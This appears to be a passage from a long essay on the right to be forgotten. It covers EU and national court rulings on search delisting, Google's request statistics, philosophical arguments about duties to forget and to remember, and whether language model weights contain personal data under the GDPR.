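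Bertoni's point about unequal access is harder to answer, because delisting is meant to create that inequality. A historian of Spanish property auctions will still come across Costeja, while a neighbour who looks him up out of curiosity will not. Defenders of the right consider this its main virtue, since the neighbour has no good use for the information and Costeja needs to get on with his life. But voters also look up names out of curiosity, and Roberts's finding that mild obstacles can be very effective censorship suggests that few of them would read a delisted page about a politician. The defence of delisting therefore depends on whether the exception for public life works.

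The court's 2014 reasoning gave little help with this question. It treated privacy and data protection as fundamental rights and cited the articles of the EU's Charter that contain them, but it described internet users' access to information only as an "interest". Kulk and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) asked in the subtitle of *Google Spain v. González* whether the court had forgotten about freedom of expression.

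In September 2019, in *GC and Others v CNIL*, the same court explicitly weighed the public's freedom of information as a Charter right. Google and the French regulator, the CNIL, had both refused delisting requests from the four people involved. One of them had come under investigation in the 1990s over the funding of a political party. The case against him ended without a trial in 2010, but most of the articles dated from its beginning and so did not mention the outcome. The court held that a search engine must delist links to sensitive data, such as a person's health, religion, political opinions or sex life, unless keeping the link is strictly necessary for the public's freedom of information. For old criminal proceedings, the search engine must consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the outcome, the time elapsed and the person's public role.

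The court also held that even when a link to an old criminal case can stay, the search engine must arrange the results to give an up-to-date picture, with pages about the current legal position at the top. This remedy adds information instead of hiding it, and the critics had asked for something similar. Zittrain had praised a Google News feature, introduced in 2007 and later abandoned, that let people mentioned in a story attach a comment to it. Bertoni, who summed up the approach as "More information, not less," also wanted people to be able to contest what they found about themselves.

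In *TU and RE v Google*, decided in December 2022, the court considered when a search engine must delist information alleged to be false. Two people connected with a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticised the companies' business model. They said the articles were wrong, and Google replied that it could not tell whether they were accurate. The court held that the person making the request must provide evidence that the information, or a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate, but does not need to win a case against the publisher first. If the evidence is good enough, the search engine must delist the article. If the inaccuracy is not obvious, it can leave the link in place until a regulator or court decides, but it must warn users about any legal proceedings it knows of over the article's accuracy.

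Someone accused of fraud on a forum that is still online could use this ruling, and few critics would object, because their complaint is about *true* information. The ruling also limits what a search engine must do when a powerful person simply asserts that an embarrassing report is false.

### How far a delisting reaches

Bertoni pointed out that someone searching in Madrid would see less than someone making the same search in Bogotá. The French regulator, the CNIL, tried to remove this difference in 2015 by ordering Google to delist links on all versions of its search engine worldwide, and in 2016 it fined the company €100,000 for refusing. Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger, a former German justice minister who sat on the advisory council that Google set up after the Costeja judgment, took a similar view, saying that protection must be global because the internet is global (The Next Web,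 2015).

Zittrain told The New York Times that France was asking Google to do something in the United States that would violate the First Amendment if the US government asked for it (*'Right to Be Forgotten' Online Could Spread*, 2015). The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 announced in *France's highest court must respect free speech* (2016) that it was intervening in the case before France's highest administrative court, alongside Human Rights Watch, Reporters sans Frontières and others.

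Google largely won in *Google v CNIL* (2019), where the EU court held that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. A search engine must delist on its versions for all EU countries and take measures that prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from getting round this. The judges observed that many countries do not recognise the right to be forgotten or balance it differently against freedom of information. However, they left national authorities free to order worldwide delisting after weighing the rights involved. The French court annulled the regulator's fine against Google in 2020.

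The ruling left in place the inequality Bertoni described between Madrid and Bogotá. The alternative would be worse, because if a rule let a French regulator decide what Colombians can find, every other government could use it too, including those that want to hide their own crimes.

### A private company as judge

Rosen predicted that the right could make Google "a censor-in-chief for the European Union". He expected the threat of fines to push companies towards deleting material in doubtful cases. The draft regulation allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's worldwide income, and the final version allows up to 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales, a member of Google's advisory council, dissented from its report. The Next Web quotes his objection to a law that forces a commercial company "to become the judge of our most fundamental rights of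 expression and privacy". He wanted the European Parliament to add judicial oversight.

Zittrain (2014) wrote in *Righting the right to be forgotten* that the arrangement turns a question of rights into a customer service issue. In a talk the following year, he explained why he expected Google to err toward removing links. As Pruitt describes it in *When Forgetting Isn't Best*, Google risks a fine if it wrongly rejects a request but faces no penalty if it wrongly grants one, so its safest course when unsure is to remove the link.

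Google's own figures allow a partial check of these predictions. Between 29 May 2014 and 16 February 2025, the last date in its published count, the company received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses. It delisted 3,028,798 (51.3%) of the addresses it had decided on and refused to delist the other 2,876,931. Annual requests rose from about 119,000 in 2019 to about 177,000 in 2024.

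| Who asked (since January 2016) | Requests |
|---|---|
| Private individuals | 1,232,212 |
| Minors | 53,368 |
| Companies | 24,506 |
| Government officials and politicians | 24,034 |
| Others | 24,714 |

Jääskinen feared that search engines would drop every link that anyone objected to, and Rosen thought a search for a complainant's name might produce a blank page. Neither has happened. Zittrain's milder forecast, that search engines would agree to most requests, is correct by a small margin. But the refusal rate doesn't show that Google judges well. Google refuses some requests because of duplicate addresses or technical problems, and others because the pages are of public interest. Nobody outside the company can check a representative sample of the pages it has delisted.

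The figures also suggest that most people who use the right are private citizens, since officials and politicians made less than 2% of the requests. In one of Google's examples, a Bulgarian politician asked it to delist eleven pages about allegedly illegal professional conduct, and it refused because of the politician's current role. In another, the company delisted a 2003 article about a Croatian family's living conditions for all the relatives who had asked. But the number of requests is a poor measure of the damage, because hiding one report about a finance minister could matter more than hiding a thousand about families like the one in Croatia.

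Defenders of the arrangement can say that Google was already a judge, since it decides which ten of several thousand pages about a person appear first, by criteria it does not fully disclose. The law only adds one criterion that Google did not choose. A person whose request fails can also go to a regulator or a court. The advisory council told the company to consider the person's role in public life and the type, source and age of the information. HuffPost UK published a summary of these criteria with comments by Floridi, a council member.

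Another defence is that no court could hold 177,000 hearings a year. Zittrain answers that public authorities could process as many requests as Google does if they too made quick decisions without a full trial. He is probably right, but governments would have to pay for it, and so far they have preferred to let Google bear the cost.

Google says that staff review each request manually, but Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process* reports that a court found the company's replies too standardised and automated to comply with the GDPR. The court gave Google until 15 November to change its procedure. Members of a digital rights association brought the case on behalf of people who make such requests, and the court was not asked whether Google had also been careless with everyone else.

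### The public's missing seat

If Google refuses a request to delist a page, the person can appeal, but if it grants one, there is no review. Zittrain objected that the decision must balance two sides, yet only one of them can complain. He thought publishers could stand in for the public. Google had begun to tell websites when it delisted their pages, and after the BBC and the *Guardian* protested in 2014, it restored some of the links. Zittrain wanted publishers to be able to reply before a decision and appeal afterwards. ARTICLE 19's *The "Right to be Forgotten"* (2016) also recommended that publishers be able to challenge requests, and that courts or independent bodies decide them.

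Zittrain also proposed that delistings expire unless the person renewed them, since an irrelevant page can become relevant again, as it would if the cobbler ran for mayor. He further suggested that search engines contribute to a database that independent academics could study to find out whether public figures were cleaning up their records.

European regulators have mostly opposed disclosing delistings to publishers and researchers. In 2020 the Swedish regulator fined Google 75 million kronor, partly because the company told website owners which pages it had delisted. The regulator thought this had no legal basis and might deter people from using their right. A court later reduced the fine. In 2022 the Spanish agency fined Google €10 million, in part for passing people's requests to Lumen, a database at Harvard that researchers use to study takedowns. The same year, in a case about inaccurate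 information, the EU court ruled that a search engine need not organise a debate between the person requesting delisting and the publisher.

The regulators have a serious reason for this. People who ask for delisting want less attention, and a notice shows a journalist exactly where to look. A publisher that objects to a delisting can write about it and bring the name back to public attention.

Google can go on delisting reports of earlier delistings for years, as the case of Thomas Goolnik shows. In 2002 the US Federal Trade Commission accused several companies and people, including Goolnik, of selling internet domain names with unapproved endings. The *New York Times* covered the case, which ended in a settlement. In 2014 Google told the paper that it had delisted five of its articles from certain searches, and the paper published a story describing all five, including its 2002 report on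 the case. Techdirt, an American technology site, commented on that story, and in August 2015 it reported that Google had delisted its comment. About ten days later, that report was also gone from European results. Google delisted later Techdirt articles in 2019 and, in 2022, the page on which the site collected its coverage of Goolnik. Techdirt's editor, Mike Masnick, inferred that the requests came from Goolnik.

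Search engines may have to delist news stories about a delisting, because these stories can repeat the old accusation next to the person's name. If they were exempt, any publisher could cancel a delisting by reporting it. The UK's data protection regulator reasoned this way in August 2015, when it ordered Google to delist nine links to news stories about the earlier delisting of a person who had committed a minor offence almost ten years before. The regulator accepted that newspapers would want to write about delisting and that readers should be able to find the stories, but it said readers did not need to find them by searching for that person's name.

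This is a good argument for the minor offender, but it is weaker for someone who makes repeated requests, because those requests are recent acts. Techdirt argued that the newsworthy fact about Goolnik was no longer the 2002 case but his use of the right to be forgotten. Spain's regulator had accepted much the same point when it refused to delist commentary on Costeja's case. Neither regulator had to hear from the publisher or from readers before it decided. Later law has done less to address this complaint than any other about the right.

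### Changing a newspaper's archive

Delisting leaves the original page alone, which is the main reason for calling it mild. *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) concerned the page itself. In 1994 the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* reported a car accident that killed two people, and named the driver, a doctor. A court convicted him in 2000, and he obtained legal rehabilitation in 2006. In 2008 the newspaper put its archive online, where a search for his name brought up the article. He asked the paper to remove his name. When it refused, the Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to replace the name with the letter X in the online version.

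Hurbain took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. By twelve votes to five, its Grand Chamber held that the order did not violate his freedom of expression. The judges accepted that press archives should, as a general rule, stay authentic and complete, and that courts should order changes only when strictly necessary. They then set out what courts must consider:

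- the nature of the archived information;
- the time since the events and since publication;
- whether the information is still of interest;
- whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since;
- the harm that the article's presence online does to them;
- how easily people can find it;
- the effect on press freedom.

The doctor was a private person, the accident had no continuing importance, and anyone could read the archive for free. The newspaper could keep its original, and the printed edition still named him.

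Replacing a name with the letter X in an online article goes further than anything the EU court ordered in Costeja's case. Delisting affects people who search for a name, but the X affects everyone who reads the article online, including historians who found it without searching for the name. Jääskinen had said in 2013 that nothing could justify making a newspaper republish an issue online with different content, which is what the order against *Le Soir* required. Unlike Orwell's Ministry of Truth, which burned the original and filed a seamless replacement, the order leaves the printed copy intact, and the X shows readers that a name is missing.

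The human rights court had already upheld a publisher's liability two years earlier, in an Italian case where an editor kept a report of a restaurant fight online after the restaurant's owner asked him to take it down. In ARTICLE 19's *Court fails to uphold high standard in right to be forgotten case*, Barbora Bukovska, the group's senior director for law and policy, warned that such an interpretation could have a serious impact on freedom of speech and access to information. Her concern is reasonable, since a small news site that risks damages for every old crime report may prefer to delete them all, without the public knowing what was deleted or a court reviewing any of the articles.

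### Countries outside Europe

Canada has moved towards the European position. Its privacy commissioner found in August 2025 that Canadians have a right to delisting in limited circumstances, and that Google had broken the country's privacy law by continuing to show certain media articles in searches for a person's name. The Canadian Press' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court* (2026) reports that Google refused to comply. The commissioner cannot issue binding orders, and the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Notice of application filed with Federal Court* (2026) announced on 28 August 2026 that the office had asked a judge to make one. A public court will therefore hear both sides before anyone can force Google to remove a link. This is close to what Wales and Zittrain wanted, though the process has taken years to reach a single person's articles.

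In India the dispute is about court records. On 29 May 2026 a Delhi High Court judge ordered search engines to remove certain judicial records from name-search results, according to Srivastava, in *Right to be forgotten*. Indian Kanoon, a widely used legal database, has challenged the ruling. *Right To Be Forgotten* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes its objection to disabling name-based search of court records. Such records are a hard case for both sides because an acquitted person has a strong reason to want the charge hidden, but open judgments let the public check on the judges.

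Brazil's Supreme Court rejected the right to be forgotten in February 2021. In 2004 the television network Globo had broadcast a reconstruction of the 1958 murder of Aída Curi, a young woman, and her family sought compensation. The court held by nine votes to one that the constitution does not allow a right to stop the media from publishing true, lawfully obtained facts on the grounds that time has passed. Courts can still punish abuses, such as an attack on someone's honour, case by case. The ruling goes further than any European decision in meeting Rosen's and Bertoni's objection to hiding the truth, but it concerned a broadcast, not search results. In 2022 Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated delisting as a separate matter and upheld an order for search engines to stop linking a prosecutor's name to old reports of suspected exam fraud.

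In the United States, the First Amendment would probably rule out applying a law like Article 17 to true information that other people publish. Rosen cites *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), in which the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a newspaper pay damages for printing a rape victim's name that it had lawfully obtained. American law does restrict the use of some old information. Credit agencies, for instance, usually cannot report a debt that is more than seven years old. But these rules apply to particular businesses that sell reports on people, not to newspapers or search engines.

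The First Amendment protects American readers from regulators removing search results, but not from search engines doing so. In 2011, New York activists sued Baidu, the Chinese search engine, for excluding their pro-democracy writing from its US search results. A judge dismissed the case in 2014 because the First Amendment protects a search engine's choice of what to show. The same principle that would have kept Costeja's auction notice in Google's results allowed Baidu to leave out the activists' articles, and they had no regulator to appeal to.

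## Do people have a moral claim to be forgotten?

Costeja got his auction notices delisted because he lived in Spain. An American in his position would have had no such right, so the law alone cannot settle whether he deserved the delisting. A moral claim to be forgotten would bind people whatever their country's laws, and would bind Costeja's neighbours and employers as well as Google. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Rima Basu (2022) defends such a claim, arguing that people sometimes have a duty to forget things about one another, even true things.

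### Stories that no longer fit

The philosopher Basu starts from the idea that a belief can wrong someone by itself. If your mother believes that you have wasted your degree, Basu thinks you have a legitimate complaint even if she never says so. Philosophers call this *doxastic wronging*, from the Greek word for belief, and many of them reject it. They would say that your mother wrongs you only if she formed the belief carelessly or lets it affect how she treats you.

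Basu then follows the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, who thinks that a person's identity consists partly of the stories that the person and others tell about them. Friends and relatives "hold" someone in an identity by keeping such stories going. They should also "let go", which Lindemann describes as "weeding out the stories that no longer fit". Basu says that her parents would wrong her if they kept thinking of her in terms of the future they had imagined before she came out.

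Basu argues that everyone has a fundamental interest in shaping their identity and how they present themselves to others. Other people's memories affect both, so if others never forget someone's past, that can stop the person from becoming a different person. Basu concludes that others have a *prima facie* duty to forget, which holds unless something more important outweighs it. The public's right to hear about misconduct from a whistleblower, for instance, can outweigh the privacy of the people involved.

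Basu uses "forgetting" to include cases where the information survives. In *no-trace forgetting* the information disappears completely, which she thinks is probably impossible to arrange because somebody has to remember what to destroy. In *archival forgetting* it still exists but is out of mind, like the emails on the 137th page of an inbox. In *siloing*, a person keeps the memory but separates it from their other thoughts. A doctor silos what she knows about your rash if she doesn't bring it up when she meets you in a shop.

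Basu's main example from public life is the American juvenile court. Early juvenile courts expunged or destroyed records so that young offenders could start adulthood with a clean slate. In 1965 the Supreme Court of Arizona described the aim as burying youthful errors "in the graveyard of the forgotten past". States weakened these protections in the 1980s and 1990s during a panic about young "superpredators", which Basu calls a racist myth. Agencies now often share a teenager's arrest record with schools and social services, and a teenager in public housing could lose their home as a result.

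In another example, someone looks up a job candidate's latest paper and finds nude photographs that a former partner posted out of revenge. The searcher did nothing wrong, but Basu thinks they should forget the pictures. She proposes more generally that if we learn something through a violation of someone's privacy, we have a prima facie duty to forget it.

That rule does not cover Costeja, because a ministry had lawfully ordered the newspaper to publish the notices of his auction. His claim has to rest on the argument about letting go. Basu says that if the notices had existed only in print, they would have ended up in a library where few people would look for them. Google instead put them at the top of the results for his name, so that even someone looking for his email address would read about his debts.

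A weak point in the argument about letting go is that a swindler who moves from town to town also has an interest in controlling how he presents himself. Basu can reply that the claim depends on the person having changed, and the swindler's old story still fits him. She adds that old evidence about someone predicts their present behaviour poorly. But somebody has to judge whether the person has changed, since the finance minister would no doubt say that he had too, and nobody can judge that without knowing the past.

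### Forgetting as the default

In the past, most people who wanted others to forget an old story could simply wait. "Forgetting has been the norm and remembering the exception," Viktor Mayer-Schönberger writes in *Delete* (2009, quoted in Jotwell). In a talk about the book, Mayer-Schönberger (2011) blamed the shift away from forgetting on digitisation, cheap storage, easy retrieval and global access. It once took effort to write something down, file it and find it again, but now it takes more effort to choose what to delete than to keep everything. His publisher, Princeton University Press, says forgetting has made possible such things as second chances and decisions unencumbered by the past.

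His best-known remedy is an expiry date that people would choose when they saved a file. Software would delete the file on that date. Under Zittrain's expiring delistings, by contrast, the information would return to search results unless somebody acted.

Mayer-Schönberger's history slightly idealizes the past. In a small village, neighbours could remember a bankruptcy for generations, and a bankrupt cobbler might have had to move away to escape her reputation. Moving would no longer help, because a search engine shows the same record in every town.

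Forgetting may also benefit the person who forgets. In *The Epistemology of Forgetting* (2010), Michaelian argues that normal human forgetting comes close to a virtue in Aristotle's sense, a mean between forgetting too much and remembering too much. His example of remembering too much is a woman psychologists called AJ, who could say what had happened to her on almost any date from most of her life. This gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or daily life, and she spent much of her time recollecting the past because each memory set off others.

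Michaelian thinks people forget because searching memory takes time, not because they run out of room. Human long-term memory has no practical limit, but if every relevant record came to mind whenever we tried to recall something, we would be slower and have less time to learn anything new. Most forgetting therefore leaves the record in place but makes it hard to retrieve, much like delisting a web page.

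*Don't forget forgetting* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2019) uses a computer simulation to study groups. In a typical run, 25 people each started with ten facts out of a hundred. The facts combined into arguments for or against a conclusion, such as a defendant's guilt, and the people took turns sharing a fact with everyone. Nobody could hold more than ten, so a new fact pushed out an old one. The researchers counted how many people ended up with the opinion that all hundred facts supported. Across all the settings they tried, when members shared facts at random, that share was about 15 percentage points higher in groups that dropped the least informative fact than in groups that forgot at random.

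Groups with unlimited memories could do better still, so the simulation supports forgetting well over forgetting badly but gives no reason to prefer forgetting to remembering. It also shows that people who use the same rule tend to drop the same fact, which the group can never recover once nobody remembers it. Fifteen years ago, the young lawyer's repossession would have looked like the least informative fact in the newspaper, so everyone might have dropped it.

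Neither study shows that the cobbler has a claim on anyone. Michaelian argues from the needs of the person remembering, and a bank might find her old default quite useful. He also limits his argument to creatures that can do only so much thinking in a given time. Computers have limits too, but one old news story would hardly slow a search engine down. The case for protecting the cobbler has to rest on what other people owe her.

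### The duty to remember

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit begins *The Ethics of Memory* (2002) with an army colonel who admitted forgetting the name of a soldier killed under his command. The admission caused public outrage, according to the Hoover Institution's review of the book. Margalit asks whether the colonel was obliged to remember the name. His answer depends on a link between memory and caring, that you cannot forget someone you care about without ceasing to care about them. The philosopher Christopher Grau similarly argues that people have a duty not to erase a loved one from their memories.

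Margalit separates *thick* relations, with family, friends and compatriots, from *thin* relations with strangers. He uses "ethics" for how we should act in thick relations and "morality" for how we should act in thin ones. Most duties to remember are ethical, and he compares them to medical advice. You ought to remember your friends if you want to have friendships, just as you ought to exercise if you want to be healthy. According to The New York Review of Books, he makes an exception for radical evil, such as genocide and the Soviet labour camps. Everyone has a moral duty to remember these crimes because they attack the idea that people owe something to one another as human beings.

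This leaves strangers with no duty to remember Costeja's debts, so Margalit and Basu conflict less than their titles suggest. They are also closer than they seem on what to do with a bad memory. Margalit told Giancarlo Bosetti, in the interview *Thick and Thin*, that he is "for amnesty not for amnesia", and that forgiving means not acting on the past. Basu says that if someone keeps a memory from influencing them, they are already treating it as forgotten. What Margalit calls forgiving without forgetting is therefore close to what Basu calls siloing.

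They differ more over communities, because Margalit thinks asking a community to forget damages the relations that hold it together. He also thinks the world would have suffered a terrible loss if Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz and wrote about it, had taken a pill to forget. The New York Review of Books raises a fair objection to his account of shared memory. If people should sustain the memories that bind their community, they are being told to remember what they already remember, which gives little help to anyone the usual story leaves out.

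Jeffrey Blustein's *The Moral Demands of Memory* (2008) begins with Nietzsche's challenge that people need a robust capacity to forget if they are to be happy and act effectively, according to a review by the philosopher Sue Campbell (2008). She finds that Blustein weighs the good and bad consequences of remembering, but also values the love, respect and acknowledgement it can express. People who remembered a crime only to prevent another could forget the victim once they had learned the lesson, whereas those who remember out of respect have a reason to continue.

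### An offender and the woman he hurt

Suppose that Daniel, at nineteen, robs a shop and beats the assistant, Ruth, blinding her in one eye. A court convicts him, and the local newspaper names them both in its report of the trial. Twenty-five years later, Daniel has served his sentence, has never offended again and works as an electrician. He wants people to stop associating him with the report. Ruth wants it kept exactly as it is, because for years people hinted that she had exaggerated, and it is the only public document that shows she told the truth.

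Basu's argument supports Daniel. The story of the violent young robber no longer fits him, and his customers learn little from it about the man rewiring their kitchen. But she also allows that there may be crimes, even crimes by juveniles, that nobody should ever forget, and that a duty to know about injustice sometimes takes precedence. She doesn't say which crimes. Forgiveness can't settle the matter either, because only Ruth can forgive Daniel for what he did to her, and nobody can demand it of her.

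Margalit's and Blustein's arguments favor Ruth. On their accounts, her family and friends would fail her if they forgot the attack, and a town that destroyed the report would withdraw its acknowledgement of what she went through.

Their claims conflict less once it is clear what each of them needs. Daniel needs customers, landlords and new friends not to judge him by the robbery, and Ruth needs the public record to confirm that it happened. Delisting the report from searches for Daniel's name would come close to meeting both needs, because people could still find it by searching for Ruth's name or for the robbery. If the newspaper deleted the report altogether, Daniel would gain little more and Ruth would lose that public confirmation.

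Some of the conflict remains, because Ruth remembers the attack and can talk about it. Her story is also his, and it would be perverse to ask her to protect her attacker's reputation by leaving out his name when she talks about her life. But if she sent the report to each of his customers, she would be adding to the punishment the court imposed. Daniel's claim also depends on his honesty. If he tells people that the police framed him, he is asking them to believe a false story in which Ruth is a liar, rather than to let go of an old one.

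The balance would shift if Daniel's crime had been beating a girlfriend. A later girlfriend would have a much stronger reason to know about it than a customer with a broken socket. In England and Wales, the scheme known as Clare's Law lets people ask the police whether a partner has an abusive past. The police can tell the person at risk without making it public.

### Peoples that agree to forget

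Whole societies have also tried to put the past behind them. In *Seven types of forgetting*, an essay first published in 2008, Connerton (2012) argues that people use the word "forgetting" for very different acts.

| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| Repressive erasure | A regime destroys records and silences witnesses |
| Prescriptive forgetting | A state openly tells people to forget, in the belief that all sides will benefit |
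| Forming a new identity | People drop memories that would get in the way of a new life, such as details of an earlier marriage |
| Structural amnesia | People remember only the connections that count in their society, such as ancestors on the father's side |
| Annulment | People store or discard information because there is too much of it |
| Planned obsolescence | Companies make products go out of date so that customers buy new ones |
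| Humiliated silence | A group avoids a subject out of shame |

Daniel and Costeja both want other people to help them form a new identity. Repressive erasure is censorship. Connerton points out that Levi and Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who wrote about the Soviet camps, testified in defiance of it. Prescriptive forgetting is the hardest to judge, because the people who order it often have something to hide.

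The classic example is the Athenian amnesty of 403 BCE. After Athens lost its long war with Sparta in 404, a group of oligarchs known as the Thirty took power with Spartan support. They killed perhaps 1,500 people within about eight months and drove many others into exile. When the exiled democrats fought their way back, they agreed to an amnesty instead of taking general revenge, and the citizens swore not to recall past wrongs.

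The philosopher Paul Ricoeur worried that this kind of command removes examples of crimes that might protect later generations, and condemns rival memories to "an unhealthy underground existence" (reported in Bryan's *Political Forgetting*, 2026). But the Athenian oath seems to have asked for less than its wording suggests. It mainly stopped people from prosecuting or attacking each other over old acts, and it did not protect the Thirty themselves unless they submitted to a public examination of their conduct. Speakers in the courts went on describing the killings. Lysias, a speechwriter whose brother the Thirty had put to death, accused one of them by name. Enforcement could still be harsh. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, a work from Aristotle's school, reports that the council executed a man without trial for breaking the oath.

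Bryan thinks political forgetting should be understood as an agreement to pay certain events and labels less attention in public life, for the sake of reconciliation, without erasing memories or banning speech. He would allow it only if the silence does not hide something that still unjustly disadvantages a group, if all the groups concerned freely endorse it, and if people can raise the subject again when they feel wronged.

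England's attempt in 1660 fails this test. After the civil war and eleven years without a king, Charles II's government passed an Act of Oblivion, which pardoned most people and set fines for insults that revived the old quarrel. The king's adviser, the Earl of Clarendon, urged people to learn the "art of forgetfulness". But the government also dug up the bodies of Oliver Cromwell and Henry Ireton, who had helped to bring down the previous king, and hanged them. Bryan judges that the forgetting disadvantaged those who had opposed the monarchy.

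South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, set up after apartheid, came closer to what Bryan has in mind. It heard victims in public and offered amnesty for politically motivated crimes only to applicants who fully disclosed what they had done. It granted amnesty to 849 of more than 7,000 applicants. Bryan sees this as remembering in order to forget, though he notes the criticism that the commission's story of reconciliation left too little room for people who did not want closure. He admits that very few cases will meet all his conditions, and he expects the conditions to be most useful for rejecting bad requests. The former officials Bertoni imagined, who ask a search engine to hide their part in a dictatorship's crimes, would fail because their victims had not agreed.

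### The Buried Giant

In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Buried Giant* (2015), peace depends on people forgetting a massacre. In Britain after King Arthur's death, Britons and Saxons live side by side in a mist that robs them of their memories. An elderly British couple, Axl and Beatrice, set out to visit a son whom they can barely recall. They learn that the mist is the breath of the dragon Querig. Arthur's men had broken a treaty and slaughtered Saxon women and children, and Merlin then enchanted the dragon so that the Saxons would not remember and take revenge. Arthur's nephew Gawain, now old, guards her in secret. Wistan, a Saxon warrior, has orders to kill her.

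Gawain makes a serious case for the mist. Children have grown up without war, and he thinks the old wounds might heal if it lasts long enough. Wistan thinks that a peace built on slaughter and a magician's trickery cannot last, and that the wrong should be punished. He kills the dragon, though he expects the Saxons to take revenge on Britons who had nothing to do with the massacre. Ishiguro does not present this as a simple victory for justice.

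The mist probably saved thousands of lives, but the Saxons, unlike the Athenians, did not know what they were giving up. An Athenian could meet his brother's killer in the street, recognise him and decide to keep the oath. The people who had wronged the Saxons made that decision for them. The Saxons could not change their minds either, since people cannot reopen a subject they don't know exists. Complete forgetting therefore can never satisfy Bryan's requirement that people be able to raise the matter again, even if everyone agreed to forget at the start.

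The mist has a gentler effect on Axl and Beatrice. Near the end they recover memories of her infidelity and of his cruelty in forbidding her to visit their son's grave. Axl wonders whether their love could have grown so strong without the mist. Beatrice has wanted her memories back for most of the journey, though she fears what they may contain.

### Not knowing, not repeating and not holding it against someone

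People who ask to be forgotten may want others not to know about their past, not to repeat it, or not to hold it against them. How reasonable each request is depends on whether it is made to a person, an archive or a machine.

A person cannot stop knowing something at will, and some philosophers conclude that nobody can have a duty to forget. Basu replies that people have some control over what they forget. In psychological experiments, people told to forget a list of words were able to do so. A list of words is much easier to forget than a violent crime, but Basu relies more on indirect control, in which people avoid dwelling on a memory and it often fades. Bryan gives the example of a transgender person's former name. A friend may still remember the name, but treats the person properly by not using it or thinking of them by it. Daniel can fairly ask his neighbours not to hold the robbery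 against him, and often not to gossip about it, but he cannot fairly ask them to stop knowing about it.

The people who read an archive are the ones who judge those recorded in it, so the useful question is who can read it and when. The US National Archives keeps individual census records closed for 72 years, which shields most people for much of their lives and still lets historians use the records later. Destroying a record makes more sense when nobody should ever have had it, as with the job candidate's photographs, but destroying every copy is hard. Basu notes that even in states that still expunge juvenile arrest records, copies can survive in other agencies with their own rules.

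With an AI model, the order of difficulty changes. The developer can fairly easily add a filter that stops the model from repeating the story of the robbery, but it is harder to make sure the story does not count against Daniel. Suppose a letting agency uses a language model to rank applicants for a flat, and the model's weights link his name to violence. The filter keeps the robbery out of the model's answers, but the link may still lower his ranking, and neither Daniel nor the agency would see why. A landlord who knew about the robbery could at least ask himself whether he was being fair. The agency could test the model by submitting the same application under different names, but few agencies would think to do this.

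Removing the information from the model may therefore be the most dependable protection Daniel can get from a machine, even though erasing a memory would be too much to ask of a neighbour. It would do little harm to historians as long as the newspaper's archive survives. But it could harm Ruth if the developer removed the whole robbery, because the model could then no longer tell people what had happened to her. To respect both of them, the developer would have to remove only the link between Daniel's name and the crime.

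## Can a person be erased from a language model?

Daniel would be best protected from a language model if its weights no longer linked his name to the robbery. Article 17 of the GDPR may let him demand this, but it covers only *personal data*, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The newspaper's report of his trial qualifies, but regulators disagree about whether the weights of a model trained on that report do.

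### Does a model contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) thinks language models do not store personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), bases this view on how models process text. Before training, software cuts each passage into *tokens*, word fragments from a fixed stock of several tens of thousands. "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied.") becomes "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how likely one fragment is to follow others in a given context. After "gel", the model may pick "ogen" to form *gelogen* ("lied") or "b" to form *gelb* ("yellow"). The name Mia Müller does not appear in the weights, and HmbBfDI concludes that they hold only general patterns from the training texts as a whole.

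The authority compares these numbers with things the EU's highest court has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each of those points to a particular person or to something connected with them. A fragment like "ller" does not, and in the authority's view neither do the numbers that connect it to other fragments.

Researchers had already got models to reproduce parts of their training data, including information about people. HmbBfDI, Hamburg's data protection authority, replies that a plausible sentence about someone may match the training data by coincidence, and only a person who has that data can check. It adds that EU case law counts only means of identifying people that are legal and don't take disproportionate effort, while attacks on a model may be illegal and take disproportionate effort.

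If HmbBfDI is right, Daniel can ask the company that runs a chatbot to correct or erase what users type in about him and what the chatbot answers, but he cannot ask anyone to change the model's weights. A company could also lawfully use a model that another company had unlawfully trained on his data.

The argument about fragments would wrongly exclude ordinary documents from personal data too. A word processor stores a letter of complaint about Mia Müller as a string of numbers, none of which is about her, and the letter is still personal data. HmbBfDI answers a related objection by pointing out that a key can recover all of an encrypted text, while no key can recover all of a model's training data. But a single sentence is enough to harm someone like Dorian, whose unusual name leads the model to produce false fraud allegations, even if the rest of the data is lost. HmbBfDI's point about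 effort is stronger, though the effort varies from model to model, and in a case like Dorian's, typing his name is enough.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, took a different view five months later in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It says that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's weights, and that information can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection. Regulators therefore have to examine each model separately. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set must be "insignificant", and so must the likelihood that users will receive such data in answers, whether or not they were looking for it. Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else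 is reasonably likely to use, including direct access to the weights.

The two conditions must hold for every person in the training data, so one man with an unusual name could be enough for a large model to fail them. The EDPB also says that a model designed to answer questions about particular people from its training data cannot be anonymous. A general chatbot that answers questions about public figures comes close to this.

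Whether removal works has legal consequences. The EDPB considers a case in which a company trains a model unlawfully and then makes it truly anonymous. The GDPR does not apply to later use of the model if that use involves no personal data, and the earlier violation does not make the later use unlawful. The regulation still applies if traces of people remain in the model.

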